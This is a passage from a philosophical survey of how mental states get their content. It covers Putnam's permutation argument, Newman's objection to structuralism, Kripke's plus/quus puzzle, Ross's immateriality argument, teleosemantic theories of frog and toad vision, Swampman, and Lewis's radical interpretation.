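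Lewis thinks that "just more theory" seems persuasive because we imagine that we decide how our words refer. If we did, any constraint on reference would be something we had said or thought, and we could reinterpret it like anything else. He gives a case where deciding does work. A detective supposes that one person committed certain murders and calls that person Jack the Ripper. The name refers to whoever did those things, if anyone did, because "murder" and the detective's other words already refer. But if we tried to introduce all our words at once, by deciding that they refer to whatever makes our whole theory true, almost any world with enough things in it would make the theory true, and in countless ways.

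So the permutation argument, like the regress argument, counts against stipulation, but for a different reason. Even if a community could decide on its whole vocabulary at once, the decision wouldn't determine what any of the words referred to. The argument leaves out causes from the start, so it doesn't show that they can't determine reference.

However, Devitt and Lewis's reply doesn't show that causes determine reference. Suppose a permutation exchanges every animal with its own surface. "Dobbin" then refers to Dobbin's surface, which is causally connected to our use of the name, so the qua problem arises again. Lewis himself suggests that the main constraint is instead that some things are naturally better candidates for reference than others.

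Causes also don't help with numbers or sets, which don't cause anything. Putnam discusses a theorem by Löwenheim and Skolem that raises the difficulty for sets. If a theory stated in first-order logic is true of an infinite collection, it is also true of some part of that collection with no more members than there are whole numbers. We can prove in set theory that some sets have more members than that. Yet the axioms of set theory, if they are true of anything, are also true of a collection too small to contain everything we thought we were talking about. So the axioms don't settle what "set" refers to.

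### Newman's objection to structure

A causal theorist might appeal to the relations among our mental states. A single state could be about many things, but a whole system of states, arranged like a map, might match only one part of the world.

The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to this kind of idea in 1928, and Lewis credits him with anticipating Putnam's argument. Newman was discussing Bertrand Russell's theory that we learn from perception about the structure of the outside world, but not what the things in it are like in themselves. He objected that any collection of things has any structure you like, as long as it has enough members.

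Suppose a map has three dots, with an arrow from A to B and another from B to C. It matches a street with three corners if traffic runs from the first corner to the second and from the second to the third. It also matches a teapot, the Moon and Napoleon if we define a relation that holds only from the teapot to the Moon and from the Moon to Napoleon. This relation is artificial, but it counts as a relation in mathematics, where a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself. A relation may include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹, or 512, relations among the three things. Every possible pattern of arrows among three dots therefore matches one of these relations, whatever the three things are.

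The objection has three steps:

1. Suppose that a system represents whatever has the same structure as it does.
2. Any collection with enough members has that structure under some relation.
3. Therefore, the system represents every collection with enough members.

If structural resemblance alone determined what a map represents, a map of Manhattan would represent only that there are at least as many things as marks on the map.

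The obvious solution is to restrict which relations count. If a map is supposed to match real distances and directions, rather than arbitrary sets of pairs, it can be wrong. Vafa and colleagues' claim that their network had a badly distorted map of Manhattan was substantial because they compared the network's moves with real connections between streets. But resemblance alone then doesn't determine what a map represents, because something else must settle which relations matter. The maker of a printed map decides this. For a mental or neural map, a theorist might appeal to causes, or to what the system does with its states.

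Even if only real relations count, a structure can match the world in several ways. Suppose a map shows only which street corners are next to each other, and the city is a plain rectangular grid that is longer than it is wide. Neighbours on the map will match neighbours in the city if we place the map correctly, but also if we rotate it 180 degrees or flip it along either axis. The structure alone doesn't determine which of these four placements is right. But if a few marks had a causal link to particular corners, the structure could settle what all the others stood for. Newman's objection is therefore decisive against the view that structure alone fixes reference, but not against using structure to extend a reference that something else has already fixed.

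### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the problem for general rules, such as the rule for adding. Suppose, as Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the case, that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that, if you want to use "+" as you did in the past, you ought to answer 5. Perhaps you always meant quus, which Kripke defined as follows:

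x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic asks which fact about you makes it true that you didn't mean quus, though he doesn't believe that you did.

You may remember learning to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But you have counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can ask whether by "count" you meant something that gives a different result for larger heaps. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Kripke suggested the word "tabair", which applies to chairs at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. If you have never come across a table or a chair at the base of the tower, your past use of "table" fits "tabair" equally well.

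The sceptic's argument runs roughly like this:

1. If you meant plus and not quus, some fact about you made it so.
2. Your past answers, instructions and experiences fit both functions.
3. Your dispositions don't make the difference either.
4. Therefore, there is no fact about which function you meant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) applies this challenge to the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words. If no fact makes "+" mean plus, we can also ask what makes someone's belief a belief that 68 plus 57 is 125.

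People most often object to premise 3. They argue that your dispositions settle what you meant. You had never added 68 and 57, but you were disposed to answer 125 if asked, and a person who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* outlines three difficulties for this proposal, concerning finitude, error and norms.

Your dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many cases. Reading out two numbers of a billion digits each, at one digit a second, would take more than sixty years, and you would die before you finished reading much longer ones. You aren't disposed to give the sum of numbers that long, so your dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for those numbers.

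People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If she means whatever function fits her dispositions, then 115 is the right answer for her, and she can't be wrong. This is the same problem as Joan's with the cows.

Finally, what you meant by "+" is supposed to determine what you ought to answer, and it isn't obvious how a disposition, which is a fact about what you would answer, could do that.

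It would be circular to repair the theory by appealing to what you would say if you had unlimited time and memory and made no mistakes. Making no mistakes means giving the right answers for the function you mean, and the theory was supposed to explain what it is to mean that function. If we drop that condition and imagine only that your brain is enormously larger, nobody knows what you would say.

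A better version looks at how you get your answers. To add 68 and 57 on paper, you add 8 and 7, write down 5 and carry 1, and then add 6, 5 and 1. You need to know only the sums of single digits and how to carry into the next column. A finite person can have all these dispositions, and together they yield the sum of numbers of any length. To compute quus by the same method, you would also need to check whether either number was 57 or more. If nothing in you carries out that check, that seems a good reason to say you weren't following quus.

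The sceptic can answer that a real person carries out the steps only so many times before she gets tired, and makes some slips before then, so we have to treat the steps as what she does when nothing interferes. Scientists make a similar idealisation when they describe how a planet would move if no other planet disturbed it, but they can say what counts as a disturbance without relying on facts about meaning. With a person, we need a reason to treat forgetting to carry a digit as interference and not as part of her method.

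Kripke argued that an adding machine's construction does not settle which function it computes, because a real machine, like a person, is finite and can break down. Suppose a gear slips whenever somebody enters 7 and 8, so that the machine gives 14. We say that the machine is meant to add and has a fault. Yet its physical behaviour perfectly fits another function, one that is like plus except that its value for 7 and 8 is 14. To call the slip a fault, we rely on what the designer intended, just as Dennett's coin machine depended on its owner.

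Kripke's argument shows that neither a finite list of answers nor a simple list of dispositions to answer determines a function. But it examines the candidates one by one, so it doesn't prove that no natural fact could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers who think there is a fact about what you meant either try to improve the dispositional theory or, as non-reductionists, say that meaning plus is a fact in its own right, which we can't explain in other terms. Non-reductionists can keep determinate original content, but they have to give up a naturalistic account of it. Papic tests several recent theories of content against Kripke's challenge and finds that none of them meets it.

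### Ross's argument that thinking isn't physical

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, drew a stronger conclusion from examples like quus. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, gives the argument in three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

Ross uses "formal thinking" to mean activities such as adding, squaring a number or drawing a valid inference. Suppose you reason that the match is off if it is raining, that it is raining, and that the match is therefore off. This reasoning is valid because no argument of its form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If nothing settled whether your reasoning had this form or another that had given the same results so far, nothing would settle whether you had reasoned validly. Ross thinks it absurd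 to say that we only ever approximate valid reasoning, because we could not then explain what we do in logic and mathematics.

For premise 2, Ross describes a function that gives the sum of two numbers for the first 10⁴⁰ years and one more than the sum after that. No calculator will last long enough to show whether it computes this function or addition, and on some estimates the universe won't either. A longer-lasting calculator wouldn't help, because we could set the change later. Kripke's sceptic would conclude that there is no fact about whether the calculator adds. Ross thinks there is such a fact, and that it doesn't add. He writes that "the machine adds the way puppets walk", because he thinks that adding means doing something that excludes every rival function, and no machine does that.

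Even if Ross is right, his conclusion applies to only part of the mind. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument but says it isn't about consciousness or intentionality in general. In Ross's Aristotelian tradition, a dog's desire for food can be directed at the food and still be entirely physical. On this view, purely physical things can't grasp abstract concepts. For example, we can understand the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, although our mental images of them look the same.

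It is hard to accept both premises. Ross supports premise 2 with Kripke's example, but Kripke's sceptic says that mental facts don't exclude quus either. If the example shows that physical processes are indeterminate, it seems to show that thoughts are too. Feser acknowledges that Ross's use of Kripke raises important questions, which the philosopher Peter Dillard has pressed, but argues that the conflict is only apparent. One could reply that we know we can add, and so know that the sceptic is wrong about thought. But a materialist also knows that she can add, and she can take this as evidence that some physical fact about her excludes quus, even if nobody has yet described that fact correctly. Calling the thought immaterial also doesn't explain how it excludes quus.

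Ross's examples also support less than premise 2. They show that a machine's outputs, however many there are, fit more than one function. But a physical process has other features, including the parts that produce the outputs and the laws that govern those parts. The calculator, for example, has no clock that would make it start adding one after 10⁴⁰ years. Ross denies that any such feature could settle what the calculator would have done in every possible case, and he is right that it would wear out long before 10⁴⁰ years had passed. But this brings back the question of which idealisations are legitimate, and Ross hasn't shown that a naturalist could never answer it. His argument still makes it harder to accept both determinate mathematical thought and a naturalistic theory of mind without explaining how they fit together.

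### How determinate our thoughts are

These arguments all seem alarming because we assume that each of our thoughts has exactly one content. We could instead accept that many of our thoughts don't.

The history of science has good examples of this, such as one Lewis mentions from Hartry Field about the word "mass" in Newton's physics. In relativity theory, physicists can distinguish an object's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases as it goes faster. Newton's followers believed that mass didn't change with speed, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum was mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. So their word seems to have referred to neither quantity in particular. This did them little harm, since even for a modern airliner the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion.

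Lewis says we can't deny this moderate kind of indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have a lot in common. He contrasts it with the radical kind in Putnam's argument.

Perception may be another case. Thomson asked whether you would notice if somebody replaced your perception of a rabbit with a perception of undetached rabbit parts. If you wouldn't, perhaps the content of perception doesn't distinguish between them. Josh Weisberg, in the same discussion under Gualtiero's post, suggested that a workable naturalistic notion of content might not need to solve the disjunction problem. It would be vaguer than the notion philosophers have wanted but would still help us predict what people do. Quine went further. *Quine's indeterminacies* quotes his remark that if people's dispositions to speak leave some cases undecided, it is "so much the worse" for talk of meaning.

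This reply is attractive for frogs and some of our own perceptions, and it drops a demand that it may be impossible for any theory to meet. It is less attractive for plus and quus. A person who has learned to add doesn't regard 125 and 5 as equally good answers to 68 + 57, and it would be strange if nothing about her made one of them wrong. The reply isn't believable for Putnam's permutations, since cats and cherries have almost nothing in common. A theory that left open which of them we were thinking about would imply that we were radically mistaken about our own thoughts.

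Quine's rabbit example is harder to judge. Perhaps no fact determines whether an infant's first thoughts about rabbits refer to whole rabbits or to their undetached parts. But an adult who follows Quine's argument has to think about each separately to see the problem. Quine would say that she distinguishes them only by using other words, such as "part" and "same", whose reference is equally open to question. That may be so, but a theory of content still has to explain how her thoughts about rabbits come to differ from her thoughts about their undetached parts.

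## Content from biological and learned functions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, so a heart that thumps without pumping is defective. We can say this without supposing that anybody designed it. Defenders of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from functions, hope to explain mistaken thoughts in the same way. If Joan's brain state B has the function of responding to horses, then B fails whenever a cow sets it off at dusk, however often this happens.

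### How a function sets a standard

On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring and the noise made no difference. A function therefore depends on history, not on what a thing can do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why we call the gland damaged.

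A biologist who says that a gland is malfunctioning is comparing it with earlier glands, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Defenders of teleosemantics can therefore appeal to malfunction without using normative terms, which a naturalistic account must avoid. They claim that a descriptive standard of the same kind distinguishes correct beliefs from incorrect ones.

In outline, a state gets its content like this:

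1. In the past, states of a certain type led some mechanism to act in a certain way.
2. Acting in that way helped the mechanism's owners when a condition C held, which is why the mechanism still exists.
3. The mechanism therefore has a function that it can perform in the usual way only if C holds.
4. The state represents that C holds, and it is inaccurate if C doesn't hold.

In Ruth Millikan's example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger about, so a splash represents danger at that place and time. Most splashes could be false alarms, since an unnecessary dive does a beaver little harm and a missed predator may kill it. A splash can therefore represent danger even if danger doesn't usually accompany it, which some statistical theories would rule out.

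A beaver's splash means danger, though no beaver had to stipulate that meaning. No one else had to have danger in mind either, the way the owner of Dennett's coin machine had balboas in mind.

Dretske combined functions with his earlier theory of information. He proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and he looked for an example of natural misrepresentation in some ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the low-oxygen mud they need to survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water where the oxygen kills them. The magnets then seem to misrepresent where the safe mud is. But Dretske saw that their function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still indicate correctly. Functions alone therefore don't solve the problem of distance, because a theory must also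 say which link in the causal chain from mud to magnet a state represents.

### What the frog's signal is about

When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, a signal in its visual system makes it dart out its tongue. Millikan treats any representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, where selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system, and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that control the tongue and the rest of the catch.

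The consumer's function is to feed the frog. Darting out the tongue fed ancestral frogs when there was food in the right place, so on Millikan's theory the signal represents that frog food is there. It represents the food rather than light or a retinal image, since neither of those can feed a frog. The frogs also needed oxygen to survive, but the signal doesn't represent oxygen. Defenders of the theory explain that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs.

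Karen Neander looks instead at what the producer responds to. In her view, a sensory state represents whatever kind of cause the visual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Selection could favour only the sensitivities that ancestral frogs had, and their eyes weren't sensitive to nutritional value. Two objects that looked and moved alike had the same effect on the frog even if only one was edible. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Neander argues that it doesn't represent the retinal image, because the system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

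The two theories allow for different mistakes. Frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

| What sets off the signal | "Frog food is there" (Millikan) | "Something small, dark and moving is there" (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Accurate | Accurate |
| A black pellet rolling past | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| A large, pale, edible moth, after brain damage | Accurate | Inaccurate |
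| A hand, after brain damage | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

Critics say that the content Millikan assigns to the frog's signal should be far more detailed. An infected fly or a nearby crow might kill the frog, so perhaps the signal represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing a signal for that condition only if it picked up information about infections and crows, which it doesn't. But if most flies are healthy, a small, dark, moving thing is a sign of healthy food as well as of food.

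Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a harder case for Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climb keeps the kimu away from them. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if it were planted among the snorf.

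Price defends Millikan by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. That is true, but wanting to avoid snorf doesn't explain why a kimu would walk up to the flag. Neander's theory does explain this, because it implies that the state represents red. Millikan reasonably asks how a tortoise could ever think that there is food ahead if a state could represent only the properties that cause it, since a tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious.

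### What toads do with moving stripes

Neander supports her view with research on toads, which catch prey much as frogs do. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared the behaviour of 20 toads with the activity of nerve cells in other toads. In the behavioural tests, a black shape moved around the toad, 70 millimetres away, against a white background. The smallest shape was a 2.5-millimetre square. The experimenters made it up to ten times longer, either along its direction of movement, like a crawling worm, or across it, like a worm standing on end. They called the second kind an "antiworm". They counted how many times a minute the toad turned towards each shape.

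The toads preferred worms to antiworms of the same size, and they turned less often as the antiworms got longer. Ewert and colleagues then looked for cells whose firing followed the same pattern. All six types they examined matched the behaviour well for worms, with correlations of about 0.9. For antiworms, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in five of the types. Only T5(2) cells, in the optic tectum of the midbrain, reached 0.9 for both. These cells also responded somewhat to other shapes, so they weren't specific to worms.

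This evidence was only correlational, and the cell recordings came from paralysed toads. Later experiments connected the cells more closely with behaviour. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes recordings from freely moving toads. When a stripe appeared as a worm, a T5(2) cell fired rapidly, and the toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the firing peaked. When the same stripe appeared as an antiworm, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still. After damage to a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the cells, neither the cells' firing nor the toads' behaviour differed between worms and antiworms. Electrical stimulation of the layer containing the cells made toads try to catch prey that wasn't there.

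The experiments make some contents less plausible. In the toads that could move, cells in the tectum responded to the actual size of a square, while cells in the retina responded to the angle it filled in the visual field. This makes the object a better candidate for the content than any one image of it, but it doesn't explain why the content isn't the whole range of images that an object of that size produces.

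However, the experiments can't decide between Millikan and Neander. A black stripe isn't food, so a toad that turns towards one is making a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. The toad turns the same number of times whichever theory is right. Ewert calls the cells prey detectors, but this doesn't favour Millikan, because Ewert defines prey by which shapes the toads try to catch. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that toads get used to repeated stimuli partly so that they don't keep approaching leaves blowing in the wind. We could say that such a toad has stopped mistaking leaves for food, or that it correctly sees small moving things and has lost interest in them.

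*How Frogs See the World* proposes that we choose the theory whose contents fit the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour, and argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because it leaves out being small, dark and moving. That is a good reason to prefer Neander's content if we want to explain how a toad's brain picks out a target. But, as Egan's frog example suggests, an explanation of how the animal lives in its surroundings may have to mention food. Perhaps the signal has both contents, since it has helped toads by correlating with both the shape and the food. Unlike Egan, someone who said this wouldn't have to make either content depend on a scientist's interests, but she would have to give up the idea that the signal has just one content.

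### Functions that come from learning

Natural selection can't have given anyone a brain state for representing carburettors, so most defenders of teleosemantics count learning as another source of functions. If an animal repeats a response because it brought a reward, the response has acquired a function within the animal's lifetime.

David Papineau applies this to human beliefs by starting with desires. He says that a desire represents the effect that led selection or reward to favour it. A belief then represents, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire it is combined with. If I want food and a belief leads me to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed. I also need to be right about where the fridge is, so Papineau has to compare many sets of beliefs to work out what each member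 contributes. Even then, the trip might fail for reasons I have no beliefs about.

Millikan proposes that selected mechanisms can give functions to the new states they produce. For example, people may have evolved a mechanism for learning to recognise individual faces. When a child uses it to learn her aunt's face, the resulting state has the function of recognising that aunt, even though the mechanism evolved long before the aunt was born. Joan might have a similar mechanism for learning to recognise species of animal. Her state B would then have the function of recognising horses, even if she also saw a cow while she was learning, because horses together with cows seen at dusk don't form a species.

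It is much less clear how any of this explains thoughts about democracy or quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so responding to them can't have helped some of our ancestors more than others. Defenders can say we build such thoughts out of simpler ones, but nobody has shown in detail how. Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) offers a theory only of sensory and perceptual representations. A review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, quotes her aim to "solve the part of Brentano's problem that is within reach".

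### Shea and the rat's map

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) also sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. He asks how states inside a brain or a machine can have meaning without an external interpreter. To answer this, he starts with tasks that a system performs successfully and examines how it performs them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea's theory has three main requirements. The system must produce some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Its history must usually explain why it produces this outcome, for example through natural selection, through learning or because the outcome helped the system survive, though Shea also allows for functions that come from design. And the system must achieve the outcome using internal parts that have useful relations to the world. Some of these relations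 are correlations, such as the one between the toad's cells and certain moving shapes. Others are structural correspondences, in which relations among the parts mirror relations among things outside the system.

Shea uses the rat's spatial map as an example of structural correspondence. If the hippocampal cells for neighbouring places excite one another, a hungry rat could find food by following the shortest chain of cells from its present position to the place where it last found food. This works only if the connections between the cells match the paths between the places. If two connected cells correspond to places on opposite sides of a wall, the rat may run into it.

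This also suggests an answer to Newman's objection that a structure matches any collection with enough members. The rat's cells match some set of objects on the Moon under some artificial relation, but that match doesn't help explain how the rat finds food. Not every match with the maze itself helps either. A map of a rectangular maze would still match if it were rotated 180 degrees, but only the original orientation explains why the rat reaches the food.

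The rat's use of its map can therefore play the role that a reader's understanding plays with a paper map, even though the mechanism that chooses the rat's route doesn't have to understand anything. A person reading a street map understands that a star stands for a station. Her understanding guides her steps and makes it a mistake to look for a park there. In the rat, the connections from the cells to its muscles guide its steps, and the history of successful journeys, along with any learning or selection that followed from them, sets the standard of success.

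In principle, we could describe everything that happens in the rat's head without mentioning places. In his earlier paper, Shea accepts this but says that such a description would leave out how the activity connects the animal to its surroundings. The same wiring in a different maze might lead the rat nowhere. He thinks content is a real property of the cells, which they have because of their organisation, their history and their relations to the environment.

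Some critics think Shea's requirements are too easy to meet. If a plant closes its flowers when the temperature changes and also when the light changes, it produces the same outcome in response to different inputs, so it may count as having representations. Tyler Burge objects to teleosemantics in general, arguing that ascribing content to plants and bacteria explains nothing about them that biology can't explain without it. Shea's defence depends on showing that content adds to the explanation, which is easier to show for the rat than for the plant.

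### Properties that selection favours together

A single trait often helps an animal through a chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes antelopes whose blood came to carry more oxygen, which let them live on higher ground. The grazing was better there, so they were healthier and had more young. All of these effects helped the trait spread, so it is hard to say which is its function. The frog's visual system likewise spread because it responded to small dark things, because this helped the frog catch them, and because eating them nourished the frog.

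Millikan and Neander each use a principle to select one link in this series, but they select different links. Nicholas Agar proposes the content "small, dark, moving frog food", and Manolo Martínez proposes something like "fly", because belonging to that natural kind explains why the other properties usually occur together.

We may not need to choose a single content for the frog's mental state. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that a theory has an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense support only one. We have no firm common-sense view about what frogs think. Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy here is mild, like vagueness, and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't spread to human beliefs.

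The problem would be more worrying if it spread to other cases. Any frog that caught a fly also caught some undetached fly parts, so selection favoured catching both. Ryder's point about systems for tracking objects may resolve this example. But if your teachers corrected your addition only for numbers below 57, they rewarded answers that fit both plus and quus, so a defender of the functional account would again have to appeal to the method you learned.

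### Swampman

Because functions depend on history, standard teleosemantic theories have the odd consequence that an exact physical copy of a person could have no beliefs. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that some particles happened to come together and form such a copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his parts have no functions and, on these theories, his brain states have no content. Davidson's friends would notice no difference when Swampman greeted them and seemed to discuss philosophy, even though he would have no beliefs about them or about philosophy.

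Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs and argue that our intuitions about him are unreliable. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. If having a certain history is part of what it is to have content, then a Swampman with beliefs is also impossible.

The comparison with water is less helpful than it looks. The molecular structure of water explains how water behaves now, including why it boils and freezes as it does. Davidson's evolutionary history explains how a creature with his abilities came to exist, but Swampman has the same abilities without that history. If Swampman sees a chair and walks around it, the activity in his brain at that moment explains his success as well as the same activity would explain Davidson's. A defender has to show that content belongs with the historical explanation. Examples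 like the damaged gland support this only if misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

Papineau replies that teleosemantics is about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so a merely possible Swampman with beliefs would not count against it. Critics object that if content could exist without a history of selection, the theory does not explain what content is.

Other philosophers change the theory of functions. Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever its history. Swampman's eyes would then have functions immediately. On theories that require a history, he could still acquire some content later, since he would soon begin to learn. On Shea's view, his states may also gain content partly by contributing to his survival. This makes the result less strange, but he would still believe nothing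 when he first said hello.

Consciousness makes the Swampman case stranger, because many philosophers think that an exact copy of Davidson would have the same experiences. If Swampman has an experience of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this sounds like content. Dretske denied that Swampman would have the experience. Neander and Papineau separate consciousness from intentionality, so Swampman could have the experience without representing anything.

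### Mistakes that happen every time

Reliable misrepresentation, illustrated earlier by the idea that objects are intrinsically heavy, is also a problem for theories based on past success. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) gives the example of colour. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, people who see a ripe tomato as red are always wrong in the same way, but the experience is still useful because it helps them find ripe tomatoes.

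Teleosemantics can allow for useful misrepresentation that is temporary. Suppose a state represents P because it helped our ancestors by occurring when P was present. P then disappears, and the state now occurs when Q is present, at first misrepresenting Q as P. If responding to Q is useful, selection will begin to preserve the state because of Q, and in later generations it will represent Q correctly. Mendelovici objects that colour experience doesn't seem to fit this pattern, because if nothing is coloured, we have probably been making the same useful mistake for as long as we have seen colours.

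Marc Artiga accepts that teleosemantics excludes stable cases like this but denies that it's a problem. A defender of the theory can say that if an experience of red has always helped people by responding to a certain way of reflecting light, it represents that way of reflecting light and is usually correct. But she would have to say this no matter what colours seemed to us to be like. Whether anything is coloured seems to depend on tomatoes and our experience of them, and it would be surprising if the usefulness of seeing red were enough to settle it.

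### Demski on optimisation

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general version of teleosemantics, in which a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. He was dissatisfied with the common comparison between beliefs and maps because a map, like the neuroscientist's map in the rat, seems to need someone to read it. His proposal also explains why a map is about a city and not the other way round. The two carry the same amount of information about each other, but people adjust the map to fit the city.

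The proposal covers speech as well as brains. Suppose you tell a friend that her hair is a mess. You chose your words to fit the state of her hair, so they are about her hair, even though she may conclude from them that you dislike her. A liar doesn't choose his words to fit the facts, but they still have meaning because other speakers of the language work to keep its words accurate.

In these examples, the people doing the optimising already have thoughts about hair or language. If all optimisation were like this, the regress would return. The proposal can explain original content only where the optimisation involves no thoughts, as in natural selection and simple kinds of learning.

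It is also hard to explain "accurately" without assuming that the symbol already has a meaning. Saying instead that the process makes the symbol carry as much information as possible about something doesn't determine what the symbol means. Suppose that, in the case of the Boston lanterns, the British were equally likely to come by land or by sea and Warren always knew which. The lanterns then carried one bit of information about the route, and they would still have carried one bit if he and Revere had reversed the code, so that one lantern stood for the sea. Revere's response to seeing two lanterns could help to settle which route they meant, as the consumer's response does on Millikan's theory.

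Not every process that makes one thing fit another should count as optimisation. A footprint fits a boot because the boot pressed into the mud, but nothing tried out different footprints and kept the best. Natural selection keeps some variants and discards others, and learning does something similar. Whether training a neural network is enough like either to give its states functions is a separate question. Yet selection keeps what helps animals to reproduce, which may not be what is most accurate. Beavers that slap the water at every suspicious shadow may leave more young than beavers that wait until they are sure. If so, selection has optimised the splash for saving beavers, not for reflecting danger accurately. Demski could reply that accuracy is often a means to survival, and that meaning arises where a process optimises for accuracy for that reason. He would then have to say how much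 accuracy selection must favour before a splash means danger, whereas Millikan's account requires only that diving helped when there was danger.

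## Content from best interpretation or from consciousness

Causal and functional theories usually explain the content of one state at a time, for example by what sets off Joan's state B or what the toad's cells are for. But when we want to know what somebody thinks, we usually consider many of her thoughts together. If Joan carries a sugar lump into a dark field, she may believe there is a horse there and want to feed it. Or she may believe there is a cow there, think that cows like sugar, and want to make friends with it. What she saw on the way and what she does next help us choose between these sets of beliefs and desires.

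Interpretationists hold that Joan's beliefs and desires are whatever the best overall interpretation of her assigns, so interpreting her is more than a way of finding out what she thinks. Davidson, Dennett and Lewis defended views of this kind. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality start from conscious experience and hold that having certain experiences is enough for thinking about certain things. Both groups hope to settle what a thought is about in cases where its causes seem to leave that open.

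### How Lewis gets beliefs and desires from behaviour and evidence

In 1974, Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl if we knew every physical fact about him but nothing about what he thinks or what his words mean. Lewis's first answer used two principles (Elliott 2023, *Radical Misinterpretation*). We should give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does. We should also suppose that he believes roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence, and that his basic desires are for the sorts of things people generally want. If no interpretation satisfies both principles perfectly, the correct one is the best compromise. If several tie, there is no fact about which is right.

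Lewis took the details from decision theory. An interpretation gives each possible world (a complete way things could be) a probability P, for how likely Karl thought it before he had any evidence, and a utility U, for how much he would like it. Once Karl has evidence e, the value to him of an action b is

V(b) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w given e and b) × U(w).

The interpretation fits Karl if he does whatever has the highest value given his evidence, and would do so given any other evidence he might have had.

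Suppose Karl takes an umbrella when he sees dark clouds and leaves it at home when the sky is clear. On one interpretation, he thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 under dark clouds and 0.05 under a clear sky, and he assigns a value of −10 to getting wet and −1 to carrying an umbrella. Under dark clouds, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, which is worse than −1, so he takes it. Under a clear sky, leaving it is worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than −1, so he leaves it. This interpretation fits his behavior, whereas one on which he loves getting wet would fit only if it also gave him very strange beliefs about umbrellas.

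How Karl would respond to evidence he never receives also matters. Elliott points out that Karl could be afraid of clowns even if the circus never came to town, because of what he would do if it came.

Elliott argues that Lewis wanted the interpretation of Karl that best matches our ordinary expectations of people, who are more or less rational and sensible. Philosophers often say instead that Lewis wanted the interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible. But everybody knows that people forget things and reason badly, so an interpretation that explained away all of Karl's blunders would be wrong about him.

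Lewis also came to think that his 1974 paper was too close to behaviourism. In the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983), he said that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way. His considered view was that beliefs and desires are inner physical states that cause behaviour, and that each gets its content from the causal role it typically has in creatures of Karl's kind. So Karl may believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that plays that belief's role in most people, even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it. Someone who is completely paralysed can have beliefs for the same reason.

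### Why an interpretation isn't a stipulation

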